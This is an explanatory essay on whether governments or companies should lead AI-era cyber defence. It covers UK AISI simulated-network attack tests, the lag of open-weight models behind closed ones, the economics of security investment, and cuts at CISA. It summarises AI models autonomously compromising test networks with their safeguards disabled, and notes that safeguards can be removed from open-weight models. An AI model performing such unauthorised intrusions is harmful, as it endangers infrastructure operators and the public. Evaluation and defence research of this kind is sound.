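# Whether governments or companies should lead AI defence, and how light regulation comes to be read as a race for dominance

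## What AI defence is and what the dispute is about

AI defence means protecting people, businesses and public services from attacks and accidents that artificial intelligence (AI) makes easier, cheaper, faster or larger. AI developers, software companies, banks, hospitals, utilities and government agencies all do part of it. People disagree about whether governments or companies should lead, most openly in the United States. Private companies there own the most capable models and much of the critical infrastructure, meaning the systems a society cannot do without, such as power, water, hospitals, banks and telecoms.

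In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (July 2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that AI companies have taken on defensive work that "should be government-led". They say new models match the best human hackers, and that keeping such models out of the wrong hands works only for a while. The US government placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic, and later revoked them, while competitors in the United States and China were already catching up. The remaining option is to make the targets harder to attack. But the federal government has cut resources at its lead civilian cyber defence agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and companies have stepped in with programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing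 and OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which aim to strengthen the security of infrastructure providers and open-source software.

Ji and Lohn argue against leaving AI defence to companies because companies have too little incentive to do all that the country needs. A company gains good publicity and safer software for its own use, and it wants to limit its liability, but nobody has charged it with securing the country. They also think companies can do only part of the job. An AI developer can use its best model to find a flaw and write a patch (a software fix), but someone then has to check that the patch works and install it on old, fragile, understaffed systems that must run day and night.

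Ji and Lohn offer no data for their point about incentives, which is reasoning about motives. Their point about patches has some independent support. Software projects often publish a fix before users receive the update, and attackers can study the fix to learn where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

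Ji and Lohn still hold AI companies responsible for threats their own products create. They want the government to do its traditional work of gathering and passing on threat information and running the response and recovery after an attack.

### What counts as a defensive measure

An AI defensive measure is a step that prevents, detects, limits or repairs harm from an AI-enabled threat. The step itself need not involve AI. For example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, keep tested backups and take offline any old system they cannot patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) gives examples from biology and fraud in which AI does the defending. A laboratory that makes DNA to order can run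 a model that compares every requested sequence with a database of pathogen fragments and halts production if it finds a match. Banks already use models that learn what normal payments look like and flag unusual ones within milliseconds.

Nouri describes defence of this kind as a "third pillar" of policy, beside limits on chip exports and the safeguards that developers build into their models. A safeguard changes what a model will do for its user. For example, OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Defensive measures limit what an attacker can do to a target, whichever model the attacker has, and even if the attacker has none.

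Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Someone investigating a break-in may need to reconstruct the attack, and a model may refuse to help because the request looks like an attacker's. A commentary in War on the Rocks makes this complaint but acknowledges that the safeguards address a real danger, because the same capability would also help attackers. One response is trusted access, in which a developer gives a powerful or less restricted model only to defenders it has vetted.

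Military use of AI is a related but separate subject. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the United States cannot outsource the foundations of its security, and compares AI with the ships and weapons that underpin its military advantage. Few people doubt that a government should command its own armed forces. It is harder to say who should lead the defence of a water company or a regional hospital. These are civilian bodies with their own budgets and computers, but a foreign state or a criminal gang can still attack them.

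### The threat as measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, has published some of the most detailed measurements of the cyber threat. Its staff build simulated company networks and have models attack them without human help. One simulation, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10. However, the network was an easy target, because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally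 set off an alarm.

AISI then built a harder test, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has automated protection on its machines, a dedicated workstation for administrators and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved the test in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

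Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats that limit what a hospital or bank can conclude from this result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems more easily than the testers had intended. Peter Haigh, an NCSC official, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI regards the figures as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. AISI may well have understated what the models can do, but the test cannot show how they would fare against a competent team that fights back. The Jakarta Post also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory, on the Canadian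 government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

Safeguards and access limits hold only while a developer keeps control of its model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and modify. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall that copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, estimates how many months such models lag behind closed ones. AISI's testers match each open-weight model with the closed model that performs about as well, then count the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June and did about as well on short cyber tasks as a closed model from February. On the simulated networks, it matched one from the previous November. That gives a lag of 4 to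 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Other measurements differ somewhat. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, significantly below the newest closed models (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart). The testing company Vals found a smaller difference in its own simulated networks, where a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met about 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which cites reporting by WIRED. The difference was wider in the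 harder of the two scenarios, where the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27.

Ji and Lohn cite early research suggesting that GLM-5.2 may already equal the leading American models on cyber tasks. AISI's figures do not support that, but they do support the weaker claim on which the argument depends, that access limits give defenders months rather than years. British officials think that capabilities comparable to those in the December test may reach open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. AISI cautions that its past estimates do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the latest jumps.

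There is much less evidence on biology and fraud. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. This does not mean that anyone had observed such help. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) looked for it directly in a randomised trial and found that models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant benefit. That is reassuring about those models, though the trial could have missed a small effect, and it is weak evidence about the stronger models released since. Bengio and colleagues consider the misuse of AI in scams well documented, but find little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

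### What "leading" involves

People who disagree about who should lead AI defence are often talking about different jobs, of which there are at least five. The first is paying for the work. The second is coordinating it, which means collecting reports of attacks, deciding which flaws are most urgent and telling everyone who needs to know. The third is deciding who gets access to the strongest models while they are still scarce. The fourth is setting binding rules, such as a duty to report a breach or to patch within a given time. The fifth is answering to the public when defence fails.

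Different parties can lead on different parts of AI defence. Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals use. The developer leads on access, because it chose who could run the model. The software vendor writes the patch at its own expense. A government agency coordinates by warning the hospitals, but each hospital must find the staff and money to install the patch, and may put it off if the law sets no deadline. If an attacker then shuts down an emergency department, the public will want an explanation from a minister, who may have had no say in most of these decisions.

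Actual arrangements are just as mixed. In Britain, public bodies test the models and advise organisations on the results, but the advice is not binding, and the organisations do the work and pay for it. In the United States, Anthropic selected the companies that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so a private company led on access. But Anthropic cannot order a water utility to install a patch, and the export controls that Ji and Lohn describe show that a government can step into access decisions. Making binding rules is the one job that a company cannot take over, since only a public authority can impose legal duties on everyone. Accountability is also hard to hand over, because voters can remove a government but not a company, which answers to its owners, its customers and the courts.

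There are three main positions on who should lead AI defence. Supporters of government leadership, including Ji and Lohn, argue that only a public authority has the duty to protect everyone, including people who are nobody's customers. Supporters of industry leadership argue that companies have the models, the money and most of the experts, and can act faster than a legislature. Supporters of shared leadership would divide the work. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, proposes that the executive branch set priorities and circulate guidance, Congress fund the weakest sectors, and a coalition of companies help to secure open-source software, small businesses and local utilities.

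The two positions are closer than their labels suggest. Ji and Lohn also speak of shared responsibility, and CSIS also gives the government a central role. They differ mainly over what should happen when the government does not act.

### Why regulation is a separate question

How heavily a government regulates AI developers does not determine how well it defends the country. A government can impose few rules on developers and still spend generously on defence. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* favours roughly this combination. It praises President Trump for repealing Biden-era regulations and also asks Congress to give more money to CAISI and the Bureau of Emerging Threats. A government could equally regulate AI companies strictly and leave the country's waterworks running on software that nobody has patched for years.

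In practice the two questions overlap. Making binding rules is one of the five jobs of leading, so a government that rules them out has already given up part of the lead. Some measures also belong to both subjects. An executive order of June 2026 called for a 30-day review of new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) before release. Such a review places a demand on developers, and it can also give defenders early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

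According to CSIS, the Trump administration believes that state-level or detailed national rules would slow innovation, and that the United States must keep up its pace to outcompete China. CSIS adds that this view "has not been substantiated" and that even some large technology companies do not share it. Once speed becomes a reason for having few rules, observers may conclude that a government leaves defence to companies to win a race, even if the real reason is a small budget or a shortage of staff.

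Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may lock in measures that do not work if it acts too early, but may leave society exposed if it waits for conclusive evidence. The dilemma is most serious for rules on developers, because a rule written for this year's models may fit next year's badly. It is less serious for much of ordinary defence. A hospital with tested backups is better off whether AI progress speeds up or stalls, and the NCSC's Haigh acknowledged that none of his advice after the December test was new.

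## Why markets supply too little defence

Much of the standard advice on cyber defence is old, yet many organisations still spend very little on defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) suggests that managers may think no attacker would bother with them, or that their organisation may be too gridlocked to change in time. Economists add that even a well-run organisation that understands its risks may also spend too little, because part of the benefit of its security goes to other people and it has no financial reason to pay for that part.

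### The investment gap

Suppose that 200 small water companies run systems that connect to one another. Each can buy a security upgrade that costs c = $100,000 and saves the buyer b = $60,000 in expected losses. The upgrade also saves each of the other companies s = $1,000, because an attacker has one fewer stepping stone towards them. A company that looks only at its own accounts buys the upgrade if b is greater than c. Society gains from the purchase if

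b + (n − 1)s > c,

where n is the number of companies. Here the left side is 60,000 + 199 × 1,000 = 259,000.

Each upgrade would therefore bring $259,000 in benefit for $100,000, yet no company buys one. If all 200 companies bought one, each would pay $100,000 and receive $259,000 in benefit, including its gains from the others' upgrades, leaving it $159,000 better off. But whatever the others do, any single company is $40,000 better off not buying. The $199,000 that goes to others is a positive externality, a benefit to someone other than the decision-maker. This kind of security is also a public good, because it protects people who did not pay for it, and protecting them leaves no less protection for anyone else.

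A subsidy only has to be slightly more than the missing $40,000 per upgrade. For 200 upgrades, it would cost taxpayers about $8 million, and society would gain a net $31.8 million, leaving aside the cost of raising the tax.

A legal mandate would work if a company expected to lose more than $40,000 by ignoring it. The companies might welcome the mandate, since each gains if all comply. Bengio and colleagues describe how AI developers that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to less cautious competitors, a problem that a mandate would also ease.

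Liability would make a company pay for losses that its weak security causes others. The company would buy the upgrade if it expected to pay for slightly more than a fifth of the $199,000 in losses. Liability may not reach that level because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, harms are often diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. If victims could recover only a tenth of their losses, the company would expect to pay $19,900 and would still not buy the upgrade.

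If s were below about $201, the upgrade would cost more than its total benefit to everyone, and the companies would be right to refuse it. Nobody has good measurements of s for real networks. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, complain that the field does not even know how many data breaches happened last year, because organisations define a breach differently and many breaches go undetected or unreported. They still think the benefits to others are large, because an organisation that holds off a sophisticated attacker forces that attacker to develop new techniques, which makes later attacks on everyone more expensive.

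One organisation's defences can also harm others. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) considers attackers who choose the target with the highest expected payoff. A bank that strengthens its defences may send them to the next bank. Suppose a $100,000 upgrade saves its buyer $150,000 but diverts attacks that cost each of 199 others $1,000. The buyer gains $50,000, while the others lose $199,000 in total.

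Bono concludes that firms probably spend too much on private defence and too little on shared detection, in which organisations combine their data to spot a campaign that none could see alone. The argument informally extends a model with one defender, and Bono has not derived the result for several. But it gives good reason to doubt that companies spend too little on every kind of security. The case for undersupply is much stronger for measures whose benefits spread to others, such as fixing shared software, passing on warnings and closing routes from one network into another.

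### How separate efforts combine

Whether voluntary effort is enough also depends on how the parties' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three possibilities, and Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems. In Varian's example of a walled city, safety may depend on the total work of all the builders (total effort), on the lowest point of the wall (weakest link) or, if there are several walls, on the highest one (best shot).

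Sharing threat information is close to the total-effort case, because each report adds to what everyone knows. In Varian's model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. If the parties are identical, their total effort stays the same as the group grows, even though the ideal amount rises. The party that values security most may also end up doing the work when another could do it more cheaply. This case favours a coordinator that can collect reports from everyone, which could be a government agency with legal powers or an industry body that its members trust.

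Bono's formal model gives some idea of what combining information could be worth. It compares how much an extra unit of effort achieves for the attacker and for the defender. A defender with a fixed number of analysts has to watch N possible points of attack. If a warning at one point reveals nothing about the others, the attacker's relative advantage grows in proportion to N. If the defender links the warnings, it grows only by the factor

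N / [1 + γ(N − 1)],

where γ runs from 0 for no linking to 1 for complete linking. With 100 points, raising γ from 0 to 0.1 cuts the factor from 100 to about 9. The formula covers points within one organisation, though Bono expects sharing between organisations to help in a similar way.

Finding and patching a flaw in widely used software is a best-shot task. One good patch can protect every user who installs it, and a second team working on the same flaw adds little. Whoever has the strongest models and engineers is best placed to do the work, and that is usually a frontier developer or a large software vendor. Hirshleifer found that undersupply tends to be worst for best-shot tasks, since everyone can wait for somebody else to act. A company with a large stake may still do the work, but it will stop when its own benefit no longer covers the cost.

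Developing a drug or vaccine against an engineered pathogen is another best-shot task, but the commercial market for one is weak. In *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) observe that companies using AI to design drugs concentrate on common diseases and do little work on rare, fast-evolving or engineered pathogens. They also tested three tools that predict whether a viral protein will bind to a human one, which could help to screen for dangerous designs. Each tool missed between 4 and 6 of 13 known interactions. Feldman and Feldman therefore want the country to be able to design and manufacture treatments quickly once a threat appears, with federal agencies leading and universities doing the research that industry neglects. A company may well be best equipped to develop a treatment, but where there are few paying customers, the government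 has to fund the work.

Defence is a weakest-link problem when one poorly protected member endangers all the rest. Screening DNA orders is an example, because an attacker needs only one manufacturer that does not screen. Connected computer networks can have the same problem. Suppose each of 100 operators has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a break-in. If their risks are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% each, it rises to about 90%, and reaching 99% would require about 99.99% each. Real risks are not fully independent, because operators often use the same software. This makes a year with no break-ins more likely than these figures suggest, but many operators may also fail at once.

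One weak operator can matter more than all the others combined. If 99 operators each have a 99.9% chance of avoiding a break-in and one has only a 90% chance, the chance that all 100 avoid one is about 82%. Bringing the weak operator up to 99.9% raises this to just over 90%, while making the other 99 perfectly safe would raise it only to 90%.

Hirshleifer found that undersupply is milder in the weakest-link case. Someone who does too little lowers their own protection along with everyone else's, so each party has a reason to match the others. If all parties are identical, the best voluntary outcome in Varian's model is also the best outcome for society. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory with human subjects in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and confirmed that people free-ride least in the weakest-link case and most in the best-shot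 case. They also note that people generally free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts.

But hospitals and water companies differ widely. When parties differ, security falls to the level that suits the one with the least to gain or the highest costs, and a larger group is more likely to include a very weak member. This favours a public authority, which can set a minimum standard for everyone and help those that cannot afford to meet it. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, the US federal government directly funds state and local governments to address cyber risks, but not private entities. A privately owned utility could therefore be the weakest link and receive none of that money.

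The form of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a party whose system fails compensates the others however careful it was. Varian shows that this can work when security depends on total effort, if the party that can prevent failure most cheaply bears the cost. It does not work in general when security depends on the weakest link, because everyone has to make an effort and a party that expects compensation has less reason to do so. A negligence rule avoids this problem because the court sets a standard of care, such as a maximum time for installing urgent patches, and only parties that fall below it have to pay.

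### How much a firm should spend on itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set the benefit to others aside and asked how much security is worth buying for the firm alone. In their model, v is the chance that an attack would succeed if the firm spent nothing more on security. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack, so the firm's expected loss is vL. If it spends z on security, the chance of success falls from v to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to maximise

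[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

It should keep spending until another dollar of security saves only a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of the function S, Gordon and Loeb proved that this point always comes before spending reaches vL/e, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A firm should therefore spend at most about 37% of its expected loss. (The 37% in the example of 100 operators is a different quantity.)

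Suppose that an attack is certain to succeed without further spending, that L is $400,000, and that S = v / (1 + z/100,000). The firm's best choice is to spend $100,000, or 25% of its expected loss. This reduces the chance that an attack succeeds to 50% and cuts the expected loss by $200,000. The firm stops there because the next dollar would save slightly less than a dollar. That is the best choice for its owners, but it may leave its customers badly exposed.

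Gordon and Loeb also found that it can be rational to spend nothing on the most vulnerable systems. In one of their examples, again with L at $400,000, spending pays only if v is between roughly 10% and 70%. Above that range, protection costs more than it saves the owner. An old hospital system that nobody can patch might be in this position. Its owner could reasonably spend nothing on protecting it, even though an attacker could use it to reach other hospitals.

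The 37% limit is not a general law. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a firm can add security gradually without large upfront costs and cares only about its average loss. They also excluded national assets and catastrophic losses, which are among the main concerns of AI defence. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* later presented a case that meets all their mathematical conditions but in which the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one smoothness condition allowed it to come close to 100%. Willemson cautions that nobody has shown that Gordon and Loeb's two families describe any real system.

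Another limitation is that the chance of an attack stays fixed, whereas real attackers respond to costs. In Varian's model of a contest between one attacker and one defender, the outcome depends on each side's cost per unit of effort divided by what it has at stake. Suppose a unit of effort costs each side $1, and the defender has $10 at stake while the attacker could gain $5. The defender's ratio of 0.10 is below the attacker's 0.20, so the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough security to deter it. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to 40 cents, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.08. The defender must then do everything it can, and the attacks still continue. Bono likewise finds that a firm should spend more when an attacker adapts to its defences.

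In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to losses borne by others. According to Bono's summary, they showed that the best level of investment for society is higher than the best level for the firm. Under the original formula, a hospital with an expected loss of $1 million should spend at most about $370,000 if it counts only its own losses. If patients and other hospitals stand to lose another $4 million, the limit for the combined loss is about $1.8 million. In both cases, the right amount could be much lower.

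### Whether undersupply means that government should lead

Dykstra and Yurcik argue that government coordination is "economically necessary rather than merely beneficial". They compare cybersecurity with public health, which improved greatly once governments collected standard data and organised the response to outbreaks. They propose a federal system that would define and count cyber incidents, fund research and coordinate the response to major attacks. Their case for common definitions is convincing, because no single company can make the others count breaches the same way.

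Undersupply is a stronger argument for public payment and binding rules than for having government do the defensive work itself. In the water example, a subsidy would change the companies' decision while leaving them in charge of their own networks. Undersupply also supports public coordination to some extent, but it has little bearing on who should decide which defenders may use the strongest models.

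Some experts close to the industry also want public money for security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, calls for public investment in security measures "that individual companies cannot justify commercially". Several authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. Independent reviewers organised by RAND, a research institute, checked whether the evidence supported the proposals.

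Cooperation is sometimes possible without a government. Countries have no world government, yet *Transnational Public Goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) shows that self-enforcing arrangements can leave them all better off in cases similar to the weakest link. Companies could make comparable agreements through contracts or industry bodies. The 200 water companies would find this difficult, however, because each would still save $40,000 by dropping out, and the others would need a way to penalise any company that did.

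Even where the market fails, a government may do no better. Officials may spend money on projects that voters notice or on groups that lobby well. They also know less about companies' systems than the companies do. Suppose a rule requires every water company to buy the upgrade, but one has an unusual old plant where it would cost $300,000. That company would have to spend $41,000 more than the upgrade is worth to everyone combined. A subsidy has a similar weakness. Some of it would go to companies that would have bought the upgrade anyway, and companies would have a reason to exaggerate their costs to get it.

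After the September 2001 attacks, Tom Ridge, then head of US homeland security, said the government needed to map the vulnerabilities of national infrastructure, set priorities and work with companies on them (quoted in *Who's To Protect Cyberspace*). Companies hold much of the information needed for such a map. Officials can pay for repairs to open-source software without knowing how each user's network is built, but they need detailed knowledge of a particular plant to prescribe controls for it.

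Dykstra and Yurcik also claim that governments can take a longer view than companies, which worry about quarterly earnings. But politicians face elections, and voters rarely notice prevented attacks. Dykstra and Yurcik themselves give an example of short-sightedness in public health, where success against infectious disease led to lower investment in controlling it, which contributed to the return of tuberculosis in the 1980s and early 1990s. Government can also be slow. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) argues that public bodies adopt AI faster than they reform how they govern it, and that this worsens their other security problems.

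Large technology platforms may solve part of the problem themselves. If one company owned 42 of the 200 water companies, each upgrade would save it $60,000 at one site and $1,000 at each of the other 41. That total of $101,000 is more than the upgrade costs, so the company would upgrade all 42 sites without a subsidy. A cloud provider has less incentive than an owner, because it gains only what its customers will pay for better security or what it would lose if they left. Still, the argument is persuasive for best-shot tasks, since a large platform can pay for a patch that also protects people who are not its customers.

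This argument is less persuasive where security depends on the weakest link. The other 158 water companies would still save only $60,000 each by upgrading, so they would not do it, and an attacker could enter through any of them. Relying on a few large suppliers also creates a risk, as when intruders reached thousands of organisations through the software company SolarWinds. Bono acknowledges that shared detection cannot prevent the initial break-in and can only help catch the attackers afterwards.

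## Whether governments have given defence too low a priority

If companies pay for too little shared defence on their own, a government can make up some of the difference. Critics say the US government has instead let its spending, staff and authority for defence shrink or stand still while AI made attacks cheaper and more capable. Most of the evidence concerns CISA, which protects federal civilian networks and helps utilities, hospitals and local governments protect theirs.

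### What would prove the charge

A budget cut does not by itself prove that a government has given defence too low a priority, since the agency may have been wasting money. The best measure is expected loss. Suppose an attack that would cost the country $10 billion has a 2% chance of succeeding in any year, so the expected loss is $200 million a year. A programme that costs $50 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk would save only $40 million, so it is not worth buying. If AI doubles the chance of a successful attack to 4%, the same programme would save $80 million and be worth buying. A government that left its budget unchanged would then be spending too little.

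Nobody can do this sum reliably for a real agency, because the probabilities are unknown and many breaches go uncounted. Workload is easier to observe. An agency that turns away half the utilities that ask for a security test probably has too few testers, although free services also attract more requests.

A third measure compares defence with other spending. A 2025 law gave the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, more than $190 billion over five years for border security and immigration enforcement, according to *Department of Homeland Security*, the department's chapter of the White House's fiscal 2027 budget. That is about $38 billion a year, roughly 15 times what the White House requested for CISA. The comparison shows that the government gave border security and immigration enforcement a higher priority, but not whether CISA had enough money.

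The budget requests do not simply move money from defence to promoting AI, two kinds of spending that critics sometimes compare. For fiscal 2026, the White House also wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's computer science research from $952 million to $346 million, according to Defense One's *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce* (2025).

### How CISA lost a third of its staff

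In April 2025, Temple-Raston and Smalley reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people, including contractors, from CISA (*Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*). By early June about 1,000 people, nearly a third of the workforce, had left, according to Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office*. Most took buyouts, with some 600 accepting a second offer and about 174 an earlier one. So many accepted that the agency considered dropping its plans for mass layoffs. The departures were formally voluntary, but a former senior official later said "I don't know anyone who wanted to leave", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

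CISA lost much of its experience as well as many of its staff. According to an internal memo, virtually all of its senior officials were among those who left. Two of those who left had run Secure by Design, a campaign to make software companies build safer products. Its chief AI officer resigned in February 2025, and more than a year later CISA had not replaced her.

On 19 November 2026, CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to figures cited at a Senate hearing and reported in MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Over the same 22 months, AI models became able to take over AISI's simulated company networks.

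The effect on CISA's work is much less certain. In August, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They acknowledged in their letter that little is known about what the cuts did or how CISA replaced the lost knowledge (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Former staff believe the agency is doing less, and they are probably right, but nobody has published a count of warnings sent or networks tested before and after the cuts.

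### What the White House requested and what Congress provided

The president proposes a budget each year, but only Congress can appropriate the money. Reports of cuts to CISA often mix proposed cuts with enacted ones. They also mix positions, which are jobs the agency may fill, with full-time equivalents, which measure a year of full-time work. A full-time job left empty for six months of the year counts as one position but half a full-time equivalent.

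| Stage | Funding | Positions | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 level | $2.87 billion | 3,732 | about 3,290 |
| Fiscal 2026 request | $2.38 billion | 2,649 | 2,324 |
| Fiscal 2026 bill in Congress | about $2.6 billion | – | – |
| Fiscal 2027 request | $2.49 billion | 2,865 | 2,528 |

Two figures circulate for the job cuts requested for fiscal 2027 because the cuts can be counted in positions or in full-time equivalents. The request would remove 867 positions, which the press often rounds to 860, or 766 full-time equivalents, according to AFCEA, an association for military and security technology.

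The different figures for the cut also describe a single proposal. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to end about $700 million of programmes ($707 million in the budget itself) while moving other work into the agency. The net cut to CISA's operating account would be about $360 million. Adding a $69 million cut in procurement and subtracting a $44 million increase in research gives a total of about $386 million. Transfers account for much of the gap between $707 million and the lower figure, because about $300 million would arrive with an office that deals with weapons of mass destruction, although SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump's fiscal 2027 budget* suggests that different starting points might explain it. The $707 million figure is therefore a better guide to what CISA's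 existing work would lose.

Congress sought a smaller cut to CISA's budget than the White House did. The fiscal 2026 bill included about $2.6 billion for the agency and barred it from reducing staff so far that it could not carry out its legal duties, according to Briefly's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain 'sufficient' staffing levels*. On that figure, Congress agreed to a little over half of the roughly $495 million cut the White House wanted. But the staffing protection came after most of the departures. The department's spending act became law only on 30 April 2026, after a 75-day shutdown over immigration enforcement.

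The fiscal 2027 cut was still a proposal in late 2026. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would cut CISA's funding by roughly 10%, according to Representative Ed Case, a Democrat who voted against it (Maui Now, *Case votes against DHS spending bill, cites cuts to cybersecurity*, 2026). On 16 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing the text of its bills for other departments.

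Even if Congress accepted the full request, CISA might not have to shrink further. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, report that the request could require 900 more layoffs. But 301 of the positions it would cut were already vacant, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) found that CISA had fewer staff in March 2026 than the request would fund. The request would mostly make existing staff losses permanent, although particular teams would close and their members could lose their jobs.

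### Which work would go

The proposed cuts fall heavily on help for other organisations. CISA's specialists carry out penetration tests, attacking an organisation's network with its permission to find weaknesses. The request would cut about 240 of these tests, or 60%, which implies a fall from roughly 400 to 160. CISA would also lose 71 field advisers who help utilities and local governments, $45 million for training outside partners, and the division that manages its relations with industry and foreign governments.

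Many of the organisations that use these services, such as small utilities with no security team, are weak links. A town's water company may go without the penetration test that a large bank can pay for.

The government is also better placed to pass on warnings, because intelligence agencies learn things that no private firm can. At the November hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and briefed officials in several places, including her state of Michigan. She said the White House proposed to cut the programme that did this. Michael LoSapio, the president's nominee to lead CISA, did not commit to keeping it.

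The same request would add 53 staff to work with the states, 137 posts that CISA considers critical and $66 million for equipment that monitors federal networks. It would also cut a programme of intrusion sensors on private networks by 75%, which CISA attributes to cheaper technology. If CISA is right, the sensors could do the same job for less money, and the cut would do less harm than its size suggests. That explanation does not apply to the reduction in penetration tests, because CISA expects to carry out fewer of them.

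### A smaller part in the response to AI

Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reports that CISA was not among the government agencies that Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview. One source told Axios that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, joined early White House calls with technology companies but had little influence on what followed. Another source, from industry, described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". These sources are anonymous, and some may have had a grievance, but several people independently gave similar accounts.

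A draft of the June executive order would have had CISA help the Treasury set up a clearing house for software flaws. CISA had previously been central to identifying such flaws and warning about them. Suzanne Spaulding, who once led the office that became CISA, thought the agency should have been helping to write the plan rather than waiting for instructions.

CISA's role then grew somewhat. By mid-June it was helping to build a classified system for deciding which AI models deserve government scrutiny, according to *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026). It is also close to gaining the power to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. A 2022 law grants this power once CISA issues a detailed rule. The shutdown delayed that work. CISA was finalising the rule in September,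 according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

Formal authority has therefore grown, but fewer people are available to use it. A reporting duty helps only if somebody reads the reports, compares them and warns the next likely victim.

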